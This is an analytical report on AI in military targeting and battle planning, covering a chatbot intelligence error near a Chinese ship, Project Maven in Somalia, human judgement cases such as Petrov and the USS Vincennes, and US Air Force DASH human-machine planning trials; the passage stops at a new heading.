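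The analyst had the best early chance to catch the error, since the material behind the answer was available and nobody else had yet relied on the answer. The error was harder for later readers to catch because the second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo but laid the claim out like an ordinary report. Readers normally take that layout to mean that a trained person has weighed the sources, so an officer who would have questioned a chatbot's answer had no obvious reason to question this document.

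Armed personnel were preparing to board when officials stopped the operation. The officials had gone back to the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". That is one person's opinion, but boarding a Chinese ship by force would have been a serious incident. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

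This error was easier to catch than the one at Minab for several reasons. The claim was dramatic and concerned a single ship, so senior people had reason to examine it, whereas the school was one entry among a thousand or more. A boarding party can turn back until the last few minutes, but a Tomahawk strike can't be undone once the missile hits. The officials could also trace the report to its source and see that the source didn't support it. At Minab, a reviewer who checked the official database would have found the same wrong label.

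The episode does not prove that human review works. The safeguard worked if a second look at the evidence is routine before any boarding, but if it depended on one sceptical officer, the next false report may get through. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for catching AI mistakes in target selection, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. It might help to require every report to state where AI contributed and to attach the passages that support its main claim. Readers of this report could then have caught the error before anyone got ready to board.

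### Early Maven in Somalia

Individual incidents cannot show whether AI makes mistakes more or less common overall. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, tried to approach that question with a longer record. It published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Maven's first years, with The Intercept on 18 November.

The study opens with an attack in Syria in October 2019, during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American cameras were trained on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander also needed to know who was in it. Nobody had been watching it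 before the alert, so there was little human observation to draw on.

For Somalia, Airwars compared the strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived there according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The main figures are in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026):

| | Two years before | Two years after |
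| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 deaths came from a higher toll per strike. This higher toll is less certain than it looks, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

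The increase in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose, which was to find more targets and speed up attacks on them. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes. The military also began to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes, and more deaths in each, without new software.

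Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. These figures are not specific to Somalia, where the models may have worked better because developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from that country.

Shabibi finds no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm. However, the data are too weak to show whether Maven caused deaths or prevented them. They also don't support Palantir's statement to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon has the records for that, and it rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

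## What do human senses and experience add, and when do they mislead?

A reviewer can catch an error like the one at Minab only by knowing something the system does not. An analyst may know that farmers on a certain road move their machinery at night during the harvest. A soldier can smell fuel, or hear fear in a colleague's voice. A commander may guess why an enemy unit has stopped, or sense that a picture is wrong before being able to explain why.

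According to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, described a mission on the Afghanistan-Pakistan border in which his team saw a girl of five or six circling their position with a herd of goats. They soon realised she was reporting their location to the Taliban by radio. An image-recognition program would probably have correctly labelled a child and some goats but missed why she was there.

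People also misread such scenes. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. Coalition forces in that area came under attack every day, so local knowledge made this mistake more believable.

### How experienced people decide

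In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how fire commanders make decisions when they have no time to compare options. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to weigh two. The original study, Klein and colleagues' *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, found signs of side-by-side comparison in less than 12% of cases. In over 80%, commanders recognised a typical situation and knew a typical response to it.

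Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. It works roughly as follows:

1. The person notices cues and matches the situation to a familiar type.
2. Recognition brings four things to mind, which Tissington (2004), in *Command decisions*, lists as expectancies, plausible goals, relevant cues and typical actions.
3. If events do not match the expectations, the person reconsiders what kind of situation it is.
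4. The person imagines carrying out the typical action. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) describes this as a fast simulation, with no full list of pros and cons.
5. If the action seems likely to work, the person takes it. If it has a flaw, they modify it, and if they cannot fix it, they move on to the next action that comes to mind.

A fire commander who sees what looks like an ordinary kitchen fire expects it to shrink when the crew sprays it. If it does not, the main fire may be somewhere else, such as the basement, and the commander should pull the crew out and look again.

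Naval officers seem to decide in much the same way. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* analyses 183 decisions from 14 real incidents, using interviews with 31 experienced personnel. In the 103 decisions about what was happening, people either matched features to something familiar or built a story that explained the facts. Recognition produced 95% of the courses of action. These figures don't measure how often people were right, and they rely on people's memories of their own thinking. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, says the model can also help explain bad decisions.

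### HMS Gloucester

Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was protecting the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. One of its officers, Michael Riley, had spent days watching American A-6 jets return from raids, often with their identification transponders off. On 25 February a new blip appeared off the coast, and Riley judged at once that it was a Silkworm, an Iraqi anti-ship missile.

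Riley had no obvious grounds for this. Klein, in *Seeing What Others Don't* (2013), explains that a Silkworm is about the size of an A-6 and flies at about the same speed, and that Riley's first radar did not measure height. He pointed a second radar at the contact and found it at about 1,000 feet, while the A-6s flew at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. He then ordered it shot down. According to the official British despatch, printed in The Gazette, the crew took less than a minute to assess the contact and fire two missiles, which destroyed the Silkworm. The despatch credits the whole operations room team.

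Riley said afterwards that the contact had been accelerating as it left the coast, but the recording showed a constant speed. He would also have needed at least three radar sweeps to see acceleration, and he had made up his mind within about five seconds. He half believed he had extrasensory perception.

Klein's team found a better explanation. Near the shore, ground echoes hid aircraft on the radar screen until they were some way out to sea. The missile flew lower than the jets, so it came out of the echoes farther from the coast than any A-6 Riley had seen, and looked as if it had covered the distance unusually fast. Riley had noticed a real difference but mistaken it for acceleration.

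This is a postwar reconstruction, though it fits the recording and Riley reluctantly accepted it. It also shows that Riley could tell the contact was not behaving like an A-6, because he had watched hundreds of them, but did not know it was a missile. An A-6 flying home unusually low would also have appeared late, and the second radar would have seemed to confirm the mistake, because both cues came from low flight. A Patriot crew later misjudged the descending Tornado in much the same way. Riley was right to act on the anomaly, given the missile site nearby. Connors, in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions*, quotes Klein as saying that people usually explain anomalies away, which makes sense most of the time.

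### Stanislav Petrov

Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had even less to go on. He was on duty at an early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983 when the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more. Recent events made an attack more believable. *Army of None*, Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, recounts that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and that the country was on alert for retaliation.

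Keating writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but in Petrov's own later account, he called them and told them the alarm was false. He based this judgement mostly on information that was not on his display. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, because five missiles would invite retaliation without preventing it. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which would detect missiles later than the satellites, had not confirmed an attack. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

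Petrov was mainly reasoning about the enemy's intent and the weaknesses of his equipment, although people often call his decision a gut feeling and he used similar words himself. He could not have learned to recognise a nuclear attack, because nobody had seen one. He was far from certain, and later put the chance that the attack was real at about even. At those odds, the harm each mistake could do matters more than the estimate. Confirming a false alarm might have led the Soviet Union to start a nuclear war, while dismissing a real attack would have lost it several minutes of warning, and radar might still have detected the missiles.

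### USS Vincennes

The crew of the Vincennes had more information than Petrov and used it badly. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members reported a military code, and later said that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The Navy's investigators found a likely source for the military code. An operator had left the transponder query pointed at the airport after the airliner moved away, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. But this does not explain the false reports of a descent. The investigators thought that stress and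 fixation on the task led people to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

In Klein's model, people can discover that they have misrecognised a situation when events don't match their expectations. An attacking fighter should descend, but this aircraft was climbing, so the crew should have reconsidered. Some of them apparently reported that it was descending, as they expected. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

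Stress and the design of the ship's system both contributed to the mistake. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare one altitude reading with the next. Later analysts pointed out that the system had changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and given the old one to another aircraft, which was descending. Someone who looked up the old number could have read out correct figures for the wrong plane. The Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress, which later shaped its training.

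### A Ranger platoon in Afghanistan

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. His men had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken casualties. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that radio intercepts indicated the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

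Ramos had followed a sensible rule by waiting until several sources agreed, but how much their agreement counts as evidence depends on whether they reached it independently. In an invented example, the figures on the ridge are equally likely to be enemy or friendly before any report, and each report is three times as likely if they are enemy. Three independent reports raise the odds that they are enemy to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If the second and third observers see what the first report led them to expect, their reports add nothing. The odds then stay at 3 to 1, or 75%, and a leader who fires has a one in four chance of firing at friendly troops.

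The Rangers' reports may have been linked in this way, since men who have heard that the enemy is closing in are likely to read any movement as enemy movement. Kahneman and Klein warn that redundant, flimsy evidence tends to produce too much confidence. Patriot batteries made a similar mistake in 2003, when their radars showed the same false missile. Ramos thinks that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome for the Rangers. That would help only if the feeds contained something that contradicted the reports, such as another platoon's recorded position.

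### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein studied how it succeeds. When they compared their views, they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must offer cues that reliably indicate what is happening, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Without these conditions, they say, an intuition that proves right is luck. Good feedback matters too, because without it people can repeat a mistake for years.

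A person's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate.

| Case | Did reliable cues exist? | Had the person learned them, with feedback? | What the judgement rested on |
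| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMS Gloucester | Yes, height in particular | Yes for returning jets, probably not for missiles | Recognising an anomaly, then checking it |
| Petrov | Few, since nobody had seen a nuclear attack | No | Reasoning about the enemy and the equipment |
| USS Vincennes | Yes, the climb and the civilian code | Probably little practice with airliners during a gunboat battle | An early label that shaped later reports |
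| Ramos | Uncertain, in smoke and rough ground | Combat experience, but probably little feedback on such identifications | Reports that agreed but may not have been independent |

Combat meets the conditions for developing expertise in some tasks but not others, even when one person does both. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. This suggests that an analyst who has studied thousands of pictures may deserve trust on whether a truck is carrying a missile launcher, but much less on what its crew intends to do next.

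Feedback also varies widely. A pilot steering an interceptor drone often sees within seconds whether the target was what it seemed, while a headquarters officer who approves fifty strikes may never learn who died. Some feedback makes judgement worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who predicted which patients would develop typhoid, then felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was infecting them. A targeting staff that counted every dead man as a fighter would get similar false confirmation.

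People in combat can therefore become good at routine work but have little chance to learn from the rare events that matter most, such as a real missile attack. Experience still helps in rare cases, because someone who knows the routine well can sense when something doesn't fit. That feeling is a good reason to check when there is time, though Riley barely had any.

### What a screen's summary leaves out

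Riley's cue was where the blip first appeared, which he could notice because he was watching the radar picture itself. If software had removed the ground echoes and shown him a tidy symbol with a speed and a heading, he would have read the contact more easily but might have lost the only sign that it was unusual. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that newborns had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Some of the signs they used were not yet in medical books, so a designer who built a screen from the books would have left them out.

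People can also miss things in raw data. On the Vincennes, a simple arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing would probably have helped more than a series of altitude readings. A summary is useful if it does the calculations people are bad at and lets them check the original data when something seems wrong. In US Air Force trials, for instance, operators found errors about cloud cover in machine-made plans.

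Summaries also tend to leave out where a claim came from and how uncertain it is. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to mention uncertainty or to ask where their data came from. AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source. A screen showing Ramos "three sources confirm" would have hidden the most important question about those sources. It would also have left out the unease he could hear in his squad leaders' voices, though hearing it did not prevent the mistake.

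### Which advantages better technology would remove

Sensors and models keep improving, so some of these human advantages may not last. Riley's is among the easiest to automate because, now that Klein's team has identified the cue, a program can measure how far from the coast each contact first appears and compare it with earlier flights, without fatigue. Kahneman and Klein's conditions also suggest that such advantages may not last, since reliable cues and plenty of feedback are good for training machines too.

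A machine can outperform the expert it copies. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg built a simple statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians judged patients from personality tests. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because people judge the same evidence differently on different days. The clinicians and the models had the same information, so the result does not apply to a soldier who can smell fuel when the machine has no sensor for it, though a better sensor might close that gap.

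Local knowledge will take longer to transfer, because someone has to record it, keep it current and get it to the people who choose targets, which is where the analyst's note about the Minab school failed. The value of a second opinion also depends on its independence as well as its accuracy. A person who works from different information may catch an error that the machine repeats every time, and so could a separately built machine, unless it learned from the same data. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that armed forces using similar AI systems may all miss the same surprise. They also argue that commanders develop judgement by repeatedly deciding for themselves. If so, officers who see only processed symbols may never develop Riley's sense of what normal looks like.

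It is harder to assess whether people read an enemy's intent better than machines do. In a commentary for RUSI, Peter Layton writes that AI arguably cannot understand human will. He expects human-machine teams to favour wars of attrition, where they can count losses, over manoeuvres meant to make an enemy panic. He suggests that this may have affected the war in Ukraine in 2023, but calls the idea unprovable. A program may not need to share an enemy's will to predict the enemy's actions, although it would have few past cases to learn from. People have the same problem, and the crew of the Vincennes misread an airliner's purpose.

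Ramos thinks humans will always have an advantage in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, but argues that AI calculates probabilities and cannot judge what a child crouching by a road is doing. The mistaken shots at the Tornado and other friendly jets suggest that air combat is less orderly than he assumes. His own experience shows that people can also judge badly on the ground, and he does not show that a future system would be worse at identifying people.

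Scharre's case is strongest on what to do after someone has been correctly identified. Better sensors could have intercepted the radio signal from the girl with the goats and identified her as a Taliban lookout. Scharre's team knew she was a lookout and still ruled out shooting her, although he believes the law of war would have allowed it. A programmer could write a rule against attacking children, but a person would first have to decide that the weapon should have that rule.

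## Do people with AI tools make better battle plans?

People notice things a machine has no data on, and software can compare far more aircraft, weapons and routes than a crew has time to consider, so the two together should plan better than either alone. Testing this requires measuring people alone, the software alone and people using the software on the same problems. The US Air Force has run the best-known military trials of this kind. It has published a good deal about how crews and software perform separately, but little about how good the plans are when crews use the software.

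### How the Air Force runs its trials

The trials, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), began in April 2025 in Las Vegas, at an unclassified site where companies and allied officers can take part. Most of the operators are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, crews first work through a simulated battle with their usual tools while programmers watch. The programmers then write software to help them, and crews test it in similar battles during the two-week event.

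The Air Force's map of command and control includes 13 kinds of battle management decision, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each of the 2025 DASH trials concentrated on one kind. DASH 1 covered what a crew could usefully do about something it had found, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. DASH 2 covered the choice of weapon, and DASH 3 covered the rest of the plan.

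Most of the published results come from press releases by Deb Henley of the Air Force wing involved. In DASH 1, teams with the software made decisions seven times faster on average than crews without it (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate as people. The sevenfold gain is one of the few figures in the series for people and software working together. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the crews fought the unaided battle first. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the software.

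### DASH 2: choosing weapons

In July 2025, six company teams and one Air Force team wrote software to pick the best available weapon for each target. The options included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers and satellites, which many of the Air Force crews knew little about.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, said that operators took about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports this as a 400-fold difference, based on 320 seconds per option for the crews and 0.8 for the software. Comparing the time for a whole set of options gives a 120-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said the software was only 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle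 management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Nobody has publicly reconciled these figures. The software was much faster by any of them, but they don't measure whether its options were good.

Some of the software's plans were flawed. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. Cloud can block infrared, so the weapon might never find its target. A person making the plan would have thought of the weather without being told to, but the software's plan looks sensible to anyone who does not check the forecast. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron hosting the trials, told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force had not supplied weather data.

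The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and adds that a single fix would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This is compatible with what Claude said. Suppose that crews and software are both right 70% of the time. About two of a crew's three options would then be good and one bad, while seven of the software's ten would be good and three bad. A crew using the software would have more good options to choose from, but also more bad ones to weed out.

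### DASH 3: building the whole plan

In the September 2025 trial, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan for problems such as moving aircraft to another base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. They typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of those from the best tool were valid.

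These figures compare the best of several tools with typical crews. If seven equally good programs each produced valid plans 80% of the time in the long run, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top program would typically score about 90% by luck alone. Luck on that scale cannot explain the gap between 48% and 97%, but the average tool probably scored below 97% and the best crew above 48%. The Air Force has not published the average tool's score or the best crew's.

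The task was also unusually hard for the crews. Ohlund says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training, gave them one hour, and kept them under stress. The crews had to absorb about 20 pages of new documents beforehand, including tables of missiles and jammers. The data were unclassified stand-ins for the real figures they knew from work. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare.

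The software started from the same documents, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. In a war, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed. DASH 3 is therefore good evidence that well-prepared software can use a lot of unfamiliar reference material faster and more reliably than people in a hurry. The military needs this ability because crews in a large war would face unfamiliar problems too. DASH 3 is much weaker evidence about an experienced crew doing its usual job.

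The trial also did not properly retest the mistake about clouds. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added it by hand as events such as an airfield closing or a delay, and a program can handle a closed airfield even if it cannot identify which sensors work through cloud.

The Air Force both sponsored the project and scored the plans. It has reason to want an accurate result, because its crews may one day depend on this software. But it has not published the scoring rules or the number of plans, and there is no mention in the published accounts of whether the judges knew which plans came from people. Using judges from outside the project, and not telling them which plans came from people, would be an easy improvement.

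Even a fair score for validity would leave out much of what makes a plan good. A plan to strike the truck carrying a missile launcher might be valid because the jet has enough fuel, the bomb suits the target and the route avoids known air defences. The strike could still fail because the truck is a decoy, or succeed while leaving a more important target alone. To measure outcomes, the Air Force would have to play the plans out against an opponent who reacts to them.

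A program could also score well by proposing only safe, obvious plans. The DASH team had looked at this risk in an earlier trial in September 2024. Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* says the team considered completeness as well as speed and correctness, checking whether the software had taken all the available weapons and choices into account. The published DASH 3 results include no figure for completeness.

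Participants' assessments were more modest than the headline numbers. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### The 2026 trials

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three kinds of decision in a trial called MASH, the "multi-decision" version of DASH. One company's program suggested what to do about a target, another's ranked the weapons, and a third's built the plan around them. Space Force personnel worked as operators alongside the Air Force crews.

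Linking programs in this way lets errors accumulate. If each of the three programs is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent and nobody catches them, the final plan is sound only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 97% each, the figure is 91%. A person who checks the result after each program could stop an early mistake from spreading, but the checks would use up some of the time saved.

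The main result from MASH so far is one officer's account in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the software they could do five or six in that time. His account describes people using the tools, so it bears directly on whether the tools help. But the team had also had a week to learn the job while the programmers improved the software. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis was still under way and that "initial trends" resembled the earlier successes.

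In the July 2026 DASH, a Space Force officer led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the battle. Ohlund said they wanted ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which are closer to real command than matching weapons to a list. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes a scientist who says the trial's data show that air and space battle managers face the same mental challenges, but gives no numbers.

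| Trial | Task | People alone | Software, or people using it | Published validity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what to do about an object | No absolute time published | People using software decided 7 times faster | Error rates about equal |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons | 3 options in 16 minutes | Software: 10 options in 8 seconds | About 70% for one tool |
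| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build plans | About 19 minutes | Software: under 1 minute | People 48%, best tool 97% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | People using software: 5 or 6 tasks in that time | None |
| DASH, July 2026 | Ambiguous problems with changing rules | None published | None published | None |

By early December 2026, the Air Force appeared to have released no dataset or technical report on any of these trials, so outsiders have only press releases and interviews. The trials' purpose partly explains this. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, who now commands the host squadron, told DefenseScoop that people go into a test expecting to pass, whereas his unit runs experiments to discover new things. Two weeks of rapid software changes are a sensible way to learn what to buy, but a poor way to measure how much better the final plans are.

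### Who reads 6,000 options?

In the DASH 2 trial, two companies' tools each produced some 300 options per problem, or more than 6,000 in an hour. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 50 hours to read 6,000 options, so keeping up with a single tool would take 50 people. A crew with one hour for about 20 problems has about three minutes per problem, enough to read six of the roughly 300 options, or 2%, and the software's ranking determines which six.

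If the ranking were no better than chance, a crew that saw only the top six of 300 options would have a 2% chance of seeing the best one. If the ranking put the best option in the top six nine times out of ten, the crew would lose little by ignoring the other 294. Ohlund said the tools could rank options by the commander's intent and the changing situation, but the Air Force has published nothing on how well they did. Experts could measure this by grading the top six and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which were which.

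DefenseScoop reported that some of the tools also showed reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. That confidence is a reason to check whether the crews made better choices, because experiments have found automation bias.

Reviewing also uses up some of the time the software saves. A crew that spends 30 seconds on each of ten options finishes in just over five minutes, while a crew that writes its own three options takes 16. The crew with the software is slower if each option takes more than about 95 seconds to review. At two minutes each, the review takes 20 minutes. Thirty seconds may be enough to see that an aircraft is too far away, but probably not to notice that a sensor will not work through the forecast cloud. A reviewer also has to work out why each aircraft is in the plan, which the people who wrote it would already know.

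Generating many options may still be useful. Ohlund argues that it keeps choices open as a battle develops. If the chosen jet breaks down, the crew can take another option without spending 16 more minutes. Software can also suggest options that people would not have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when something needs investigating, people automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. To help people notice such alternatives, a screen showing the best option of each kind, such as one aircraft, one ship and one satellite, might work better than one showing the top six of 300 if those six are nearly the same.

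### Are people and AI better together than apart?

Many studies outside the armed forces have compared people, AI and the two together. The standard summary, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pools 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

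In the typical experiment, people with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than the people or the AI working alone, whichever was better, with an effect size of 0.23. Leaving the whole task to the stronger of the two would have given a better result.

The outcome depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Where people were better alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people. Where AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and equally accurate AI, illustrate the difference:

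| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people and AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. The combination came close to that limit on birds but was less accurate than the AI alone on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

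DASH 3 looks more like the hotel reviews, because the best software did far better than the crews. Crews with that tool would probably produce better plans than crews without it, but they might also make some good plans worse by changing them. In DASH 2, people and software made errors at about the same rate, and people had information about the clouds that the software lacked, so they had much more opportunity to correct each other.

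Results also depended on the type of task. When people had to choose from a fixed set of answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, though this gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Software that hands a crew 300 finished plans may therefore move the crew from writing a plan, a creative task where combinations tend to do well, to picking one from a ranked list, a choice where they tend to do badly. Nguyen takes a rough plan from the tools and builds on it, which keeps more of the creative work. None of the DASH results compares these two ways of working.

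Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated the analysis to cover only generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The update draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and the results were similar. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Only 54 experiments could be used for the second comparison, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, with small checks by the three researchers.

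As long as commanders want a person to approve each plan, a military buyer cannot choose software alone, so the gain over people alone is the better guide to whether a tool is worth having. The shortfall is a reason to reconsider who does what. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across very different experiments, and none of the DASH trials has tested it. In a planning cell, the software might check fuel, range and timing, while the crew decides which targets matter and looks for anything missing from the data.

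The experiments may also understate what people can do, because most gave them little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study ran a single session of about 30 rounds without practice, and only ten of the 74 told people whether they had been right. Where the AI explained its advice but people got no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although that estimate is uncertain and no study had deliberately varied the feedback.

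In the July 2026 DASH, crews and programmers could see live measurements of how the crews carried out the planning process in each run. They did not measure whether the plans would have worked.

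## When should operators join design and testing?

Operators can contribute at any stage of design and testing, but they can change less if they join late. The DASH software that proposed infrared weapons for cloudy weather had no weather data, and any experienced battle manager could have told the programmers that it needed some. The omission did little harm in a two-week trial, but fixing it in a finished product might require the supplier to connect a new data source, retrain the model and test everything again.

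### What operators can change at each stage

Operators can change the most when the problem a tool will solve is still being chosen. Project Maven began as a tool for intelligence analysts, and the Army first put a military intelligence brigade in charge of its part. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET case study, describes how officers in the 18th Airborne Corps worked with Maven's leaders to redirect it towards choosing targets for artillery and missiles. The Army sends this corps to sudden crises. The change took money from the intelligence staff's original plans and caused friction.

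Setting requirements turns the problem into things a supplier must deliver. For the truck carrying a missile launcher, a programmer might aim for the most accurate label. An artillery officer would also ask for a position less than five minutes old, because a correct label is useless once the truck has driven away.

Image-recognition models learn from pictures that people have labelled. Someone has to decide whether a launcher under netting counts as a launcher, and whether to include the farm machinery that appears on the roads at harvest time. If a labeller marks crane lorries as launchers, the model learns the mistake, and a test whose pictures are mislabelled the same way will score it as correct. Analysts who know the area should therefore check both the training and test pictures.

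Operators can shape the display fairly late, since a change such as moving a picture's date to the top of the screen requires no retraining. In operational testing, the intended users try the system under near-real conditions. They can show that it fails and persuade a commander to restrict or refuse it, but by that stage they can seldom get a different product.

Tools need to be reviewed after fielding because conditions change. According to Probasco, soldiers using Maven noticed that an algorithm became less accurate as the weather shifted, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Their observation was useful because it reached someone who could act on it, unlike the 2019 note about the Minab school.

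### How the DASH sprints work

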